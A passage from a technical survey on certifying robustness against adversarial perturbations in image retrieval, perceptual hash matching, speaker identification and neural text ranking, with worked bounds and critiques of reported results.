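| CARS, 50 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
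| CARS, 300 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Products, 1 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Products, 50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Products, 300 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Unlike the interval method, this one produces some certificates for photographs of ordinary size, but they cover only tiny perturbations. The smallest possible edit to an ordinary image file, changing one value by one brightness step, has an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.004. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows one-step changes to at most six of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, and a limit of 0.05 to at most 162. Certificates for classifiers commonly use an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5.

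The lists are also very long. A search hardly helps a user who still has to look through 300 of 1,000 images. CUB has 100 test species, so a gallery of 1,000 contains about ten photographs of each. A random list of 50 then includes the right species about 40% of the time, and a random list of 300 about 97% of the time. The search engine that ignores the query would again beat every certified CUB score in the table at K = 50 and K = 300. The same is true of CARS, which has nearly as many test classes.

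Chance is harder to work out for the products. According to the paper, the queries and the gallery are random samples of the 60,501 test photographs. With about five photographs per product, only about one query in ten would then have a match among 1,000 gallery images, too few for an ordinary Recall@1 of 0.75. The selection must have favoured products with several photographs in some way the paper does not describe.

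Much of the loss comes from sampling error. Increasing the number of copies from 100,000 to a million raised certified Recall@300 on CUB at 0.01 from 0.65 to 0.82 for query attacks, and certified Recall@1 on the products from 0.03 to 0.07. The second gain amounts to four more queries out of only 100.

Less noise preserves more of the ranking but certifies less. With $\sigma=0.1$, smoothed Recall@50 on CUB was 0.88 instead of 0.42, but no query on any of the three datasets had a certificate at 0.05. This is expected from the formula, which at this noise level guarantees that an image at a half-distance of 0.30 stays ahead only of images beyond 0.68. Even unrelated images, whose embeddings are at right angles to the query's, are only at 0.71.

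### The cost of a gallery certificate

Kakizaki and colleagues count the network runs needed for a certificate with 100,000 noisy copies and 1,000 gallery images. A certificate against query attacks takes 101,000 runs, one for each noisy copy of the query and one for each gallery image. A certificate against gallery attacks takes 100,000,001 runs, because every gallery image needs its own 100,000 noisy copies.

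The second certificate takes about 50 hours on one graphics card, as voting would for a gallery of this size. Here too, the operator can reuse the noisy embeddings for later queries. Storing them takes about 51 gigabytes, and comparing a query with all of them takes about 13 billion multiplications, roughly as many as three runs of a ResNet-50. The initial computation is still impractical for a large shop, because a gallery of a million images would need 100 billion runs, or nearly six years on one card.

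Averaging squared distances would remove the storage problem. For embeddings of length 1,

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\tfrac14\lVert f(c+\eta)-f(q)\rVert_2^2\Bigr]=\tfrac12\bigl(1-f(q)\cdot g(c)\bigr),$$

where $g(c)$ is the average of the noisy embeddings of $c$. This is also the average of a number between 0 and 1, so the same limits apply. The operator would only have to store one averaged vector per image and could rank the gallery by inner products, as ordinary search engines do. Computing the averages would take as many runs as before.

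To reduce the number of runs, Kakizaki and colleagues suggest a smoothing method for classifiers that draws noise from a second distribution and certifies more with fewer samples, though they expect that adapting it to retrieval may not be straightforward. *RRISE* uses a second network to predict the sampling result and corrects the predicted radii with a one-time calibration so that they are valid with high probability. Such calibration normally assumes that new images resemble those used for calibration. This assumption is a weak point for retrieval because attackers choose their images deliberately and a shop's stock changes.

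The noise also has to go on either the queries or the gallery images. The two choices produce different averages and may produce different rankings, and each certificate covers only its own ranking. An operator who needs protection against attacks on both queries and gallery images therefore cannot simply combine the two certificates. The interval method avoids this problem because it leaves the encoder and the ranking unchanged.

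### Search engines that skip most of the gallery

All of these certificates assume that the search engine compares the query with every gallery image, but with very large galleries it usually does not. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used toolkit for vector search, notes that comparing everything becomes too slow for large datasets. Exact shortcuts exist but give no speedup in high dimensions. Engines therefore use an *index*, a data structure that quickly finds a few promising candidates but sometimes misses a near neighbour.

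A certificate can fail when the index misses a neighbour, even if all the distances stay within their limits. In the sketch with five points, photograph A stays nearest to the query under any shift of the embedding below 0.071. Suppose an index divides the plane by a vertical line at −0.05 and searches only the side where the query lies. The unaltered query at (0, 0) is on the same side as A, so the search finds A. After a shift of 0.06 to the left, the query is on the other side, with B and D, and the search misses A although it is still the nearest image.

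We can repair the certificate for this type of index. Such indexes usually give each cell a centre and search the cells whose centres are nearest to the query. Choosing the cells is therefore a nearest-neighbour search among fixed points, so we can apply the same rank limits to the centres. If the centre of an image's cell is certain to stay among those searched, and the image is certain to stay in the exact top K, then the image stays in the results, because skipping other cells can only remove competing images.

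Many current indexes are graphs instead. The search moves from one stored vector to a neighbouring one that is closer to the query, so the result depends on a long chain of comparisons. In *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, Indyk and Xu (2023) constructed datasets on which several popular graph indexes need time proportional to the size of the dataset to reach reasonable accuracy. In one case, the search visits at least a tenth of all vectors before finding any of the nearest ones. Ordinary galleries are probably much easier to search, but a certificate cannot rely on that. Indyk and Xu also prove a guarantee for one slower way of building such an index, but it covers only approximate neighbours in data of limited intrinsic dimension.

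An approximate nearest-neighbor guarantee is too weak to certify ranks. It typically ensures only that the returned image is at most, for example, 1.1 times as far away as the nearest one. If the embeddings are evenly spread in 20 dimensions, about $1.1^{20}\approx7$ images are that close, and the guarantee allows an index to return any of them. With a factor of 2, about a million images qualify.

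#### When the index itself is random

Some indexes draw random numbers when they are built. The usual proofs show that such an index answers any query fixed in advance correctly with high probability, but an attacker does not have to fix the query in advance. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) notes that a randomised structure may succeed on one query and fail on a nearby one picked by an adversary. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris et al., 2026) cites an attack on a standard kind of hashing-based index, in which the attacker uses relatively few queries to learn enough about the hash functions to make the search fail.

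Andoni and colleagues propose indexes that provably withstand such an attacker. Most of these need space that grows with the square root of the number of queries, a factor of about a thousand for a million queries, because they keep many independent copies of the index to hide its random choices. They also describe indexes that, with high probability, are correct for every possible query at once. A certificate needs this kind of guarantee because it must cover all the perturbed queries together. However, these indexes need extra space proportional to the number of dimensions, which Andoni and colleagues consider impractical for high-dimensional data, and the answers are still only approximate.

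Search is harder to protect than estimation because a search algorithm has to return an actual item from the dataset and can't add a little noise to it. An algorithm that returns a number can hide its inner workings by rounding the number or adding noise.

Vote-based certificates are less sensitive to this. Cohen's theorem applies to the whole search as a black box, including any index it uses, so the guarantee covers the results the engine actually returns. Index errors only lower the vote shares.

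#### Compression and re-ranking

Large engines also compress stored embeddings to save memory, so they work with estimated distances. Douze and colleagues note that the quality of these estimates is only an indirect measure of how good the resulting list of neighbours is. If the query itself stays uncompressed, compression does not invalidate a certificate against query attacks, because the compressed vectors are still fixed points from which the operator can compute the distance limits. But near-duplicates may get the same code, which leaves their order with no margin.

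Compressing the query, or an image that the attacker can alter, weakens the certificate more because a small movement of the embedding may change its code and make the distance jump. The operator then has to widen the distance bounds by the largest possible compression error. If the gap between the tenth and eleventh results is a typical 0.004, an error of 0.002 on each distance closes it, and nothing can be certified.

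Re-ranking can undo part of the harm. *Vector and Line Quantization for Billion-scale Similarity Search on GPUs* (2019) describes it as the last step of a search, in which the engine re-sorts a list of candidates by more accurate distances. *Searching in one billion vectors* (2011) reports that this step becomes more important as the database grows and adds little to search time. Exact distances restore the right order among the candidates, but they cannot recover an image the first stage left out. A certificate for the exact ranking therefore holds only if the candidate list is certain to contain the true top K for every perturbed query.

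This is possible for an engine that scans all the compressed vectors. The operator can measure how far each embedding moves when it is compressed, and so knows the largest error $e$ in the gallery. The estimated distance from an uncompressed query to any image is wrong by at most $e$. The engine takes the K-th smallest estimated distance, adds $2e$, and keeps every image up to that value. These images include the true top K for every query, so re-ranking them by exact distances gives the same list as an exact search. With $e=0.02$, K = 10 and the even spread in 20 dimensions assumed before, the engine would have to re-rank at most about 67 images. Re-ranking a fixed number of candidates is more common, but it does not guarantee the same list.

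## Matching, few-shot recognition and text search: tasks where certificates carry over more easily

Image retrieval is hard to certify because the gallery is large and changing, near neighbours compete for the same places in the ranking, and an attacker may alter either the query or the gallery images. Some related tasks compare pictures, voices or documents similarly but have only some of these difficulties, so their certificates help show which difficulties matter most.

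### Do two pictures match?

A *perceptual hash* is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone compresses, resizes or crops a picture. Platforms use perceptual hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Facebook's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash to recognise copies of banned pictures. The system hashes each upload, compares the result with the stored hashes of banned pictures, and reports a match if the difference is below a fixed threshold. An attacker may alter a banned picture until it no longer matches (*evasion*), or alter a harmless picture until it matches a banned one (*collision*).

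Whether two pictures match is a yes-or-no question, and the answer does not depend on any other stored picture. Near-duplicates in the database therefore cannot split the vote, and adding a picture leaves every existing certificate valid. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this to certify existing hashes without retraining them. Its system, DualShield, adds Gaussian noise to both the stored picture and the upload, hashes the two noisy copies, and counts how often they match. If the majority answer's share is at least $\underline p$, Cohen's theorem guarantees that the answer stays the same for every perturbation of the upload with an $\ell_2$ size below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$.

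In the threat model, the attacker changes only the uploaded picture. Because the proof treats the two pictures as one long input, it would also hold against an attacker who altered both, as long as the combined change stayed below the certified radius.

DualShield also alters each picture before the platform publishes it. This *hardening* changes pixel values by up to 16/255 so that later copies match more reliably under noise. Anyone who downloads the picture then starts from the hardened version.

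Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes on 300 matching pairs each, with $\sigma=0.1$ and 5,000 noisy copies. Voting alone gave an average certified radius of 0.252. At a radius of 0.2, it certified 51% of the pairs for NeuralHash and between 69% and 100% for the other hashes. Adding hardening raised the average to 0.299 and certified every pair at 0.2 for all eight hashes.

Seven of the eight hashes have the same average radius, 0.2993. This is the largest radius that can be proved with 5,000 noisy copies at this noise level and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, so practically every noisy copy of every pair must have matched. This radius therefore reflects the settings more than the hashes, and using 100,000 copies could have raised it to about 0.38. Even that is small for pictures of 512 × 512 pixels. A change of size 0.3, spread evenly over all the pixel values, is less than a tenth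 of a brightness step.

The attacks in the same paper were far larger. The smallest, at size 40 (about eleven brightness steps per value), almost never succeeded against the full defence. At size 180, attackers who knew the defence succeeded 30.8% of the time. Averaged over three attack sizes, the success rate fell from 98.6% without a defence to 43.8% with voting alone and 11.8% with both voting and hardening.

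Hardening leaves visible changes in texture for some hashes, and for one, SSCD, it raised the share of cropped, rotated or otherwise edited copies that the system missed from 0.5% to 23.6%. It also helps only if the platform publishes the picture first. An offender who already has the original of a harmful picture can start from that, so the result for voting alone is more relevant for such pictures.

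### Training a hash for both attacks

Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *CERTPHASH* (2025), train a new network instead. It learns to reproduce the hashes of PhotoDNA or PDQ, and its loss has one term for each attack. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between two hashes that still counts as a match. To prevent evasion, the training pushes down an upper limit on how far any perturbed image's hash can be from the hash it should have. To prevent collision, it computes a lower limit $L$ on the difference between the hashes of two perturbed images and adds the penalty

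$$\max(0,\ \Delta-L).$$

The limits come from bound propagation, which combines intervals with tighter linear bounds. The collision term is necessary because a hash that gave every picture the same code would be safe from evasion. Without this term, the trained network wrongly flagged many different pictures as copies.

On COCO photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the network was certifiably robust to evasion on every test picture at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, compared with 0.01% of pictures for an adversarially trained network of the same kind. The certificate also covers the photographs at their original size if the system shrinks them by averaging neighbouring pixels, because no value in the small picture can then change by more than the largest change in the original. A hash can work at this low resolution because it only has to recognise copies, whereas a search engine for birds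 or handbags needs finer detail.

The fixed threshold helps too. A PhotoDNA hash has 144 numbers, and two hashes match if their differences add up to no more than 1,800, or 12.5 per number on average. This threshold is loose enough that even a network with ordinary training was certified for 97.4% of the pictures at 1/255 and 57.3% at 2/255. When Kakizaki and colleagues tried to certify ranks at 2/255, their ordinary encoder got no certificates. The networks and pictures differ, so the comparison only suggests that a fixed threshold leaves a wider margin than a place in a ranking.

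#### Proving that pictures do not collide

The evidence of robustness against collisions is much weaker. Yang and colleagues work backwards through the network to find, for each test picture, a region containing every input whose hash would match. They count the picture as safe if its region overlaps no other. At PDQ's usual threshold, 95.4% of MNIST test pictures passed, but the network had four layers, since the backward computation does not scale to larger ones.

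The check can also miss collisions because the solver searches for each region only within 96/255 of the test picture. Two different digits usually differ by more than that at some pixel, so a different digit with a matching hash could fall outside the search. An attack on the same kind of network, changing each pixel by at most about 13/255, produced a collision in 21% of attempts. This does not contradict a certificate for 8/255, but it leaves little room to certify larger changes.

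A forward test would be simpler. If no allowed perturbation moves a hash by more than $m$, then altering one of two pictures cannot make them match when their hashes differ by more than $\Delta+m$. The test needs only the bounds already computed for evasion, so it should work on larger networks, but it may fail for many pairs if $m$ is close to $\Delta$.

Tests by Sun and colleagues show why evasion certificates mean little without a check for collisions. At the threshold they used for all eight hashes, the CertPHash network that imitates PDQ matched 100% of unrelated pairs, yet DualShield still certified it at the maximum radius. The network that imitates PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs, so a harmless upload compared with a thousand banned pictures would match about 59 of them.

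Yang and colleagues report a much better result, with an average score of 0.98 for telling edited copies from other pictures, compared with 0.92 for PDQ. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often an edited copy is closer to the original than an unrelated picture is. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so a hash can score well and still produce too many matches at the one threshold the platform uses.

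### Recognising a speaker from a few recordings

In *few-shot* recognition, a system learns a new class from a handful of examples. It averages their embeddings into one vector, the *prototype*, and assigns each new input to the class with the nearest prototype. Speaker identification works this way. An operator enrols each speaker with a few recordings, and the system later decides which enrolled speaker is talking.

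Pautov and colleagues certified such systems by averaging the embedding over noisy copies, as RetrievalGuard does. For embeddings of length 1, the average $g(x)$ moves by at most about $0.8/\sigma$ per unit of change in the input. Dividing its distance from the flat boundary between two prototypes by this rate gives a certified radius. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the prototypes, also scaled to length 1, that distance is

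$$m=\frac{g(x)\cdot(c_1-c_2)}{\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert_2},$$

and the radius is $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}\,m\approx1.25\,\sigma m$.

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, bound how much $m$ can change instead of how far the whole vector can move. This gives the same radius as the test along a single line, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\bigl((1+m)/2\bigr)$, with prototypes in place of gallery images. For $m=0.2$ the radius is $0.253\sigma$, barely larger than the $0.251\sigma$ from Pautov's formula, which already uses the exact boundary.

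The newer formula helps more when $m$ is large, but in practice $m$ is limited. If two prototypes are at right angles and the averaged embedding coincides with the first, $m$ is 0.71, and the radius is $1.05\sigma$ with the newer formula and $0.89\sigma$ with the older one. This explains why Korzh and colleagues found only a marginal improvement, and even that may be partly an artefact. They print the older formula with the squared distance between the prototypes in the denominator, which does not give the distance to the boundary. If their code does the same, it understates the older method's radius whenever the prototypes are more than 1 apart.

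#### The nearest rival may not be the most dangerous

The theorem uses only the two prototypes nearest to the averaged embedding. This does not guarantee that the nearest prototype stays the same, because a third may be slightly farther away but have a closer boundary. Suppose the averaged embedding has inner products of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.49 with three prototypes. The second prototype belongs to a similar voice and lies 0.4 from the first, while the third lies 1.4 from the first.

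| Rival | Lead of the first prototype | Distance between prototypes | $m$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.32σ |
| Third | 0.11 | 1.4 | 0.079 | 0.10σ |

The theorem would certify a radius of $0.32\sigma$, but the argument supports only $0.10\sigma$. Computing the radius for every rival and taking the smallest fixes this.

The procedure also allows each distance estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance of sampling error, and with 1,118 enrolled speakers there are 1,119 estimates. By Korzh and colleagues' formula, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 67%. The true error rate is probably much lower because the limits are cautious, but the certificate does not prove that. Dividing the permitted error among all the estimates would make the sampling allowance only about 40% larger.

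#### What it certifies on VoxCeleb

Korzh and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 118 speakers from VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity interviews. In the standard setting, the system had to identify the speaker from 1,118 enrolled people, each represented by a prototype made from five recordings. Without noise or attack, two common encoders, ECAPA-TDNN and Pyannote, were correct 95.0% and 88.3% of the time, respectively.

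With noise of $\sigma=0.01$, the plotted results cover certified $\ell_2$ radii of only a few thousandths. A three-second clip has 48,000 values between −1 and 1, so a perturbation of size 0.004 spread evenly across them changes each by less than one step of a 16-bit recording. Certified accuracy fell as the number of enrolled speakers grew from 118 to more than 7,000. It rose with longer clips and with more recordings per speaker, though both gains levelled off. Computing one certificate took about 30 seconds with Pyannote and 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN.

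Here, Cohen's certificate, which labels each noisy copy and takes a vote, is simpler and gave larger radii. Korzh and colleagues defend their method because it does not need class probabilities, which an encoder trained by metric learning may not provide. But voting does not need them either, since it can label each noisy copy by its nearest prototype. Each person has one well-separated prototype, so near-duplicates do not split the vote.

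They also note that their method cannot directly handle *verification*, where the system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Verification uses one reference voice and a threshold instead of two competing prototypes. This is the same problem as hash matching, so Sun and colleagues' vote would apply.

Neither approach covers a new recording of the same speaker. The certificate protects one clip against small changes, and another clip by the same person may lie closer to a boundary.

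### Keeping altered pages out of the top K

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* introduces CertDR, a method that certifies that no page ranked below K can enter the top K when an attacker replaces its words with synonyms. The attacker may alter any of these lower-ranked pages, but not the query or the pages already in the top K.

This one-sided guarantee is easier to prove. The score of the page in K-th place is fixed, so it is enough to show that no altered page can reach it. The attacker must close the whole gap by raising his own page's score, whereas the gallery attacker of Kakizaki and colleagues can close it from both sides. The guarantee also holds however many lower pages change at once, since each is compared with the same fixed score.

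CertDR works with a ranking model that reads the query $q$ and a document $d$ together and returns a relevance score between 0 and 1. It makes many copies of the document in which each word is randomly replaced by a word from a set of similar ones, and averages their scores to get $\bar f(q,d)$. The proof uses the overlap between the sets for a word and its synonyms. If $o_w$ is the smallest share that the set for word $w$ has in common with the set for one of its synonyms, and the attacker may replace $E$ words, the average score can rise by at most

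$$o_d=1-\prod_{j=1}^{E}o_{w_j},$$

where the product runs over the $E$ words with the smallest overlaps. The random copies of the original and of the altered document form two overlapping groups, and $o_d$ is the share that does not overlap. The top K is certified if

$$\bar f(q,d_K)-\bar f(q,d_{K+1})>\max_d o_d,$$

where the maximum covers all documents below rank K.

If the attacker may replace three words with overlaps of 95% each, $o_d$ is about 0.14, so the K-th document must lead the next by more than 0.14. The experiments consider the hardest case, in which the attacker may replace every word. The documents average 1,129 words, and at that length even an overlap of 99.9% for each word would give $o_d\approx0.68$. Useful certificates therefore require nearly all words to have exactly the same sets as their synonyms. The estimates, from 1,000 copies, also have a sampling error of 0.086.

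The method makes search results worse. On MS MARCO, a standard web search dataset, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.443 to 0.364, or to 0.226 without training on altered documents. For each query, the score is 1 if the first relevant document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, with no credit below tenth place.

The paper found that ranking models were harder to certify than text classifiers. It suggests two possible reasons, that ranking is a more complex task and that a guarantee for a list is more demanding. The second is more convincing, because the test depends on the gap between two neighbours in a list.

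#### Voting on which document is better

*RobustMask* drops the assumption that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use. It hides randomly chosen words, uses a model to judge which of two documents is more relevant, repeats this many times, and takes the majority result for each pair. Hiding words can remove the attacker's changes altogether, whereas adding Gaussian noise to an image leaves the perturbation in every copy.

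A simple count shows how this can support a certificate. Suppose a document has 100 words, the attacker changes 5, and each copy keeps 10. The chance that a copy contains none of the changed words is

$$\binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx0.58.$$

The votes from the other 42% of copies may change. If the document won only 5% of its comparisons against the K-th document before the attack, it can win at most 47% afterwards, so it still ranks lower. The vote share alone cannot give a stronger guarantee, because every copy that contains a changed word could in principle produce the vote the attacker wants.

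*RobustMask* reports certificates at K = 10 for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, even though it allows more kinds of changes. It also reports a drop of only 1 to 2% in ranking quality on MS MARCO. The success rate of an actual word-substitution attack fell from 57.4% to 16.7%.

The paper also reports certifying more than 20% of candidates in the top ten against any change to up to 30% of their content, which is a different measure and a much harder condition. By the simple count, copies that keep two words of a 100-word document would contain a changed word 51% of the time, so a certificate would need either masking that leaves only one word or more information about how the model votes.

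Both methods protect only the re-ranking of a candidate list, which had 100 documents in the CertDR experiments. If an attacker alters a page so that the first stage retrieves it, the certificate does not cover that page, because it was not on the original list.

### Which differences matter

The table compares these tasks with classification and image retrieval.

| Task | Number of outputs | Fixed in advance? | One score per output? | What the attacker may change |
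|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Often 10 to 1,000 classes | Yes | Yes | The image |
| Hash matching | Two: match or no match | Yes | Yes, the difference between hashes | The upload |
| Speaker identification | 118 to about 7,300 speakers in the tests | Until someone enrols | No, distances between embeddings | The recording |
| Text search | About 100 candidates | No, new for each query | Yes, a relevance score | Documents below rank K |
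| Image retrieval | The whole gallery | No | No, distances between embeddings | The query, or gallery images |

Having few outputs or a single score is only a limited advantage for certification. CertDR certified few queries even though text search has only about 100 candidates, because two neighbouring documents can have almost equal scores. The halved distances of Kakizaki and colleagues allow the same kind of proof as a single score. It does help if the model can push relevant and irrelevant documents towards opposite ends of the scale.

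Whether the attacker can change the query or the stored items matters more. All the noise-based hashing and speaker certificates assume a fixed reference, and the text certificates assume a fixed top K. None would hold unchanged if the attacker could alter every stored item. Fixed outputs matter mainly because designers can train for wide margins, as they do for classes, or choose a generous threshold, as they do for hashes.

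A search engine could also use a threshold and return every image within a fixed distance of the query, instead of the ten nearest. Whether an image appears would then depend only on its own distance, so new uploads could not push it out, and near-duplicates would appear together. The operator could no longer fix the number of results, and images close to the threshold would still have no certificate. If embeddings are evenly spread in 20 dimensions and a threshold of 0.8 returns about ten images, on average one image lies within 0.002 of the threshold. The exact set of results would therefore be about as fragile as an exact top ten, but the operator could still certify most of the images in it individually.
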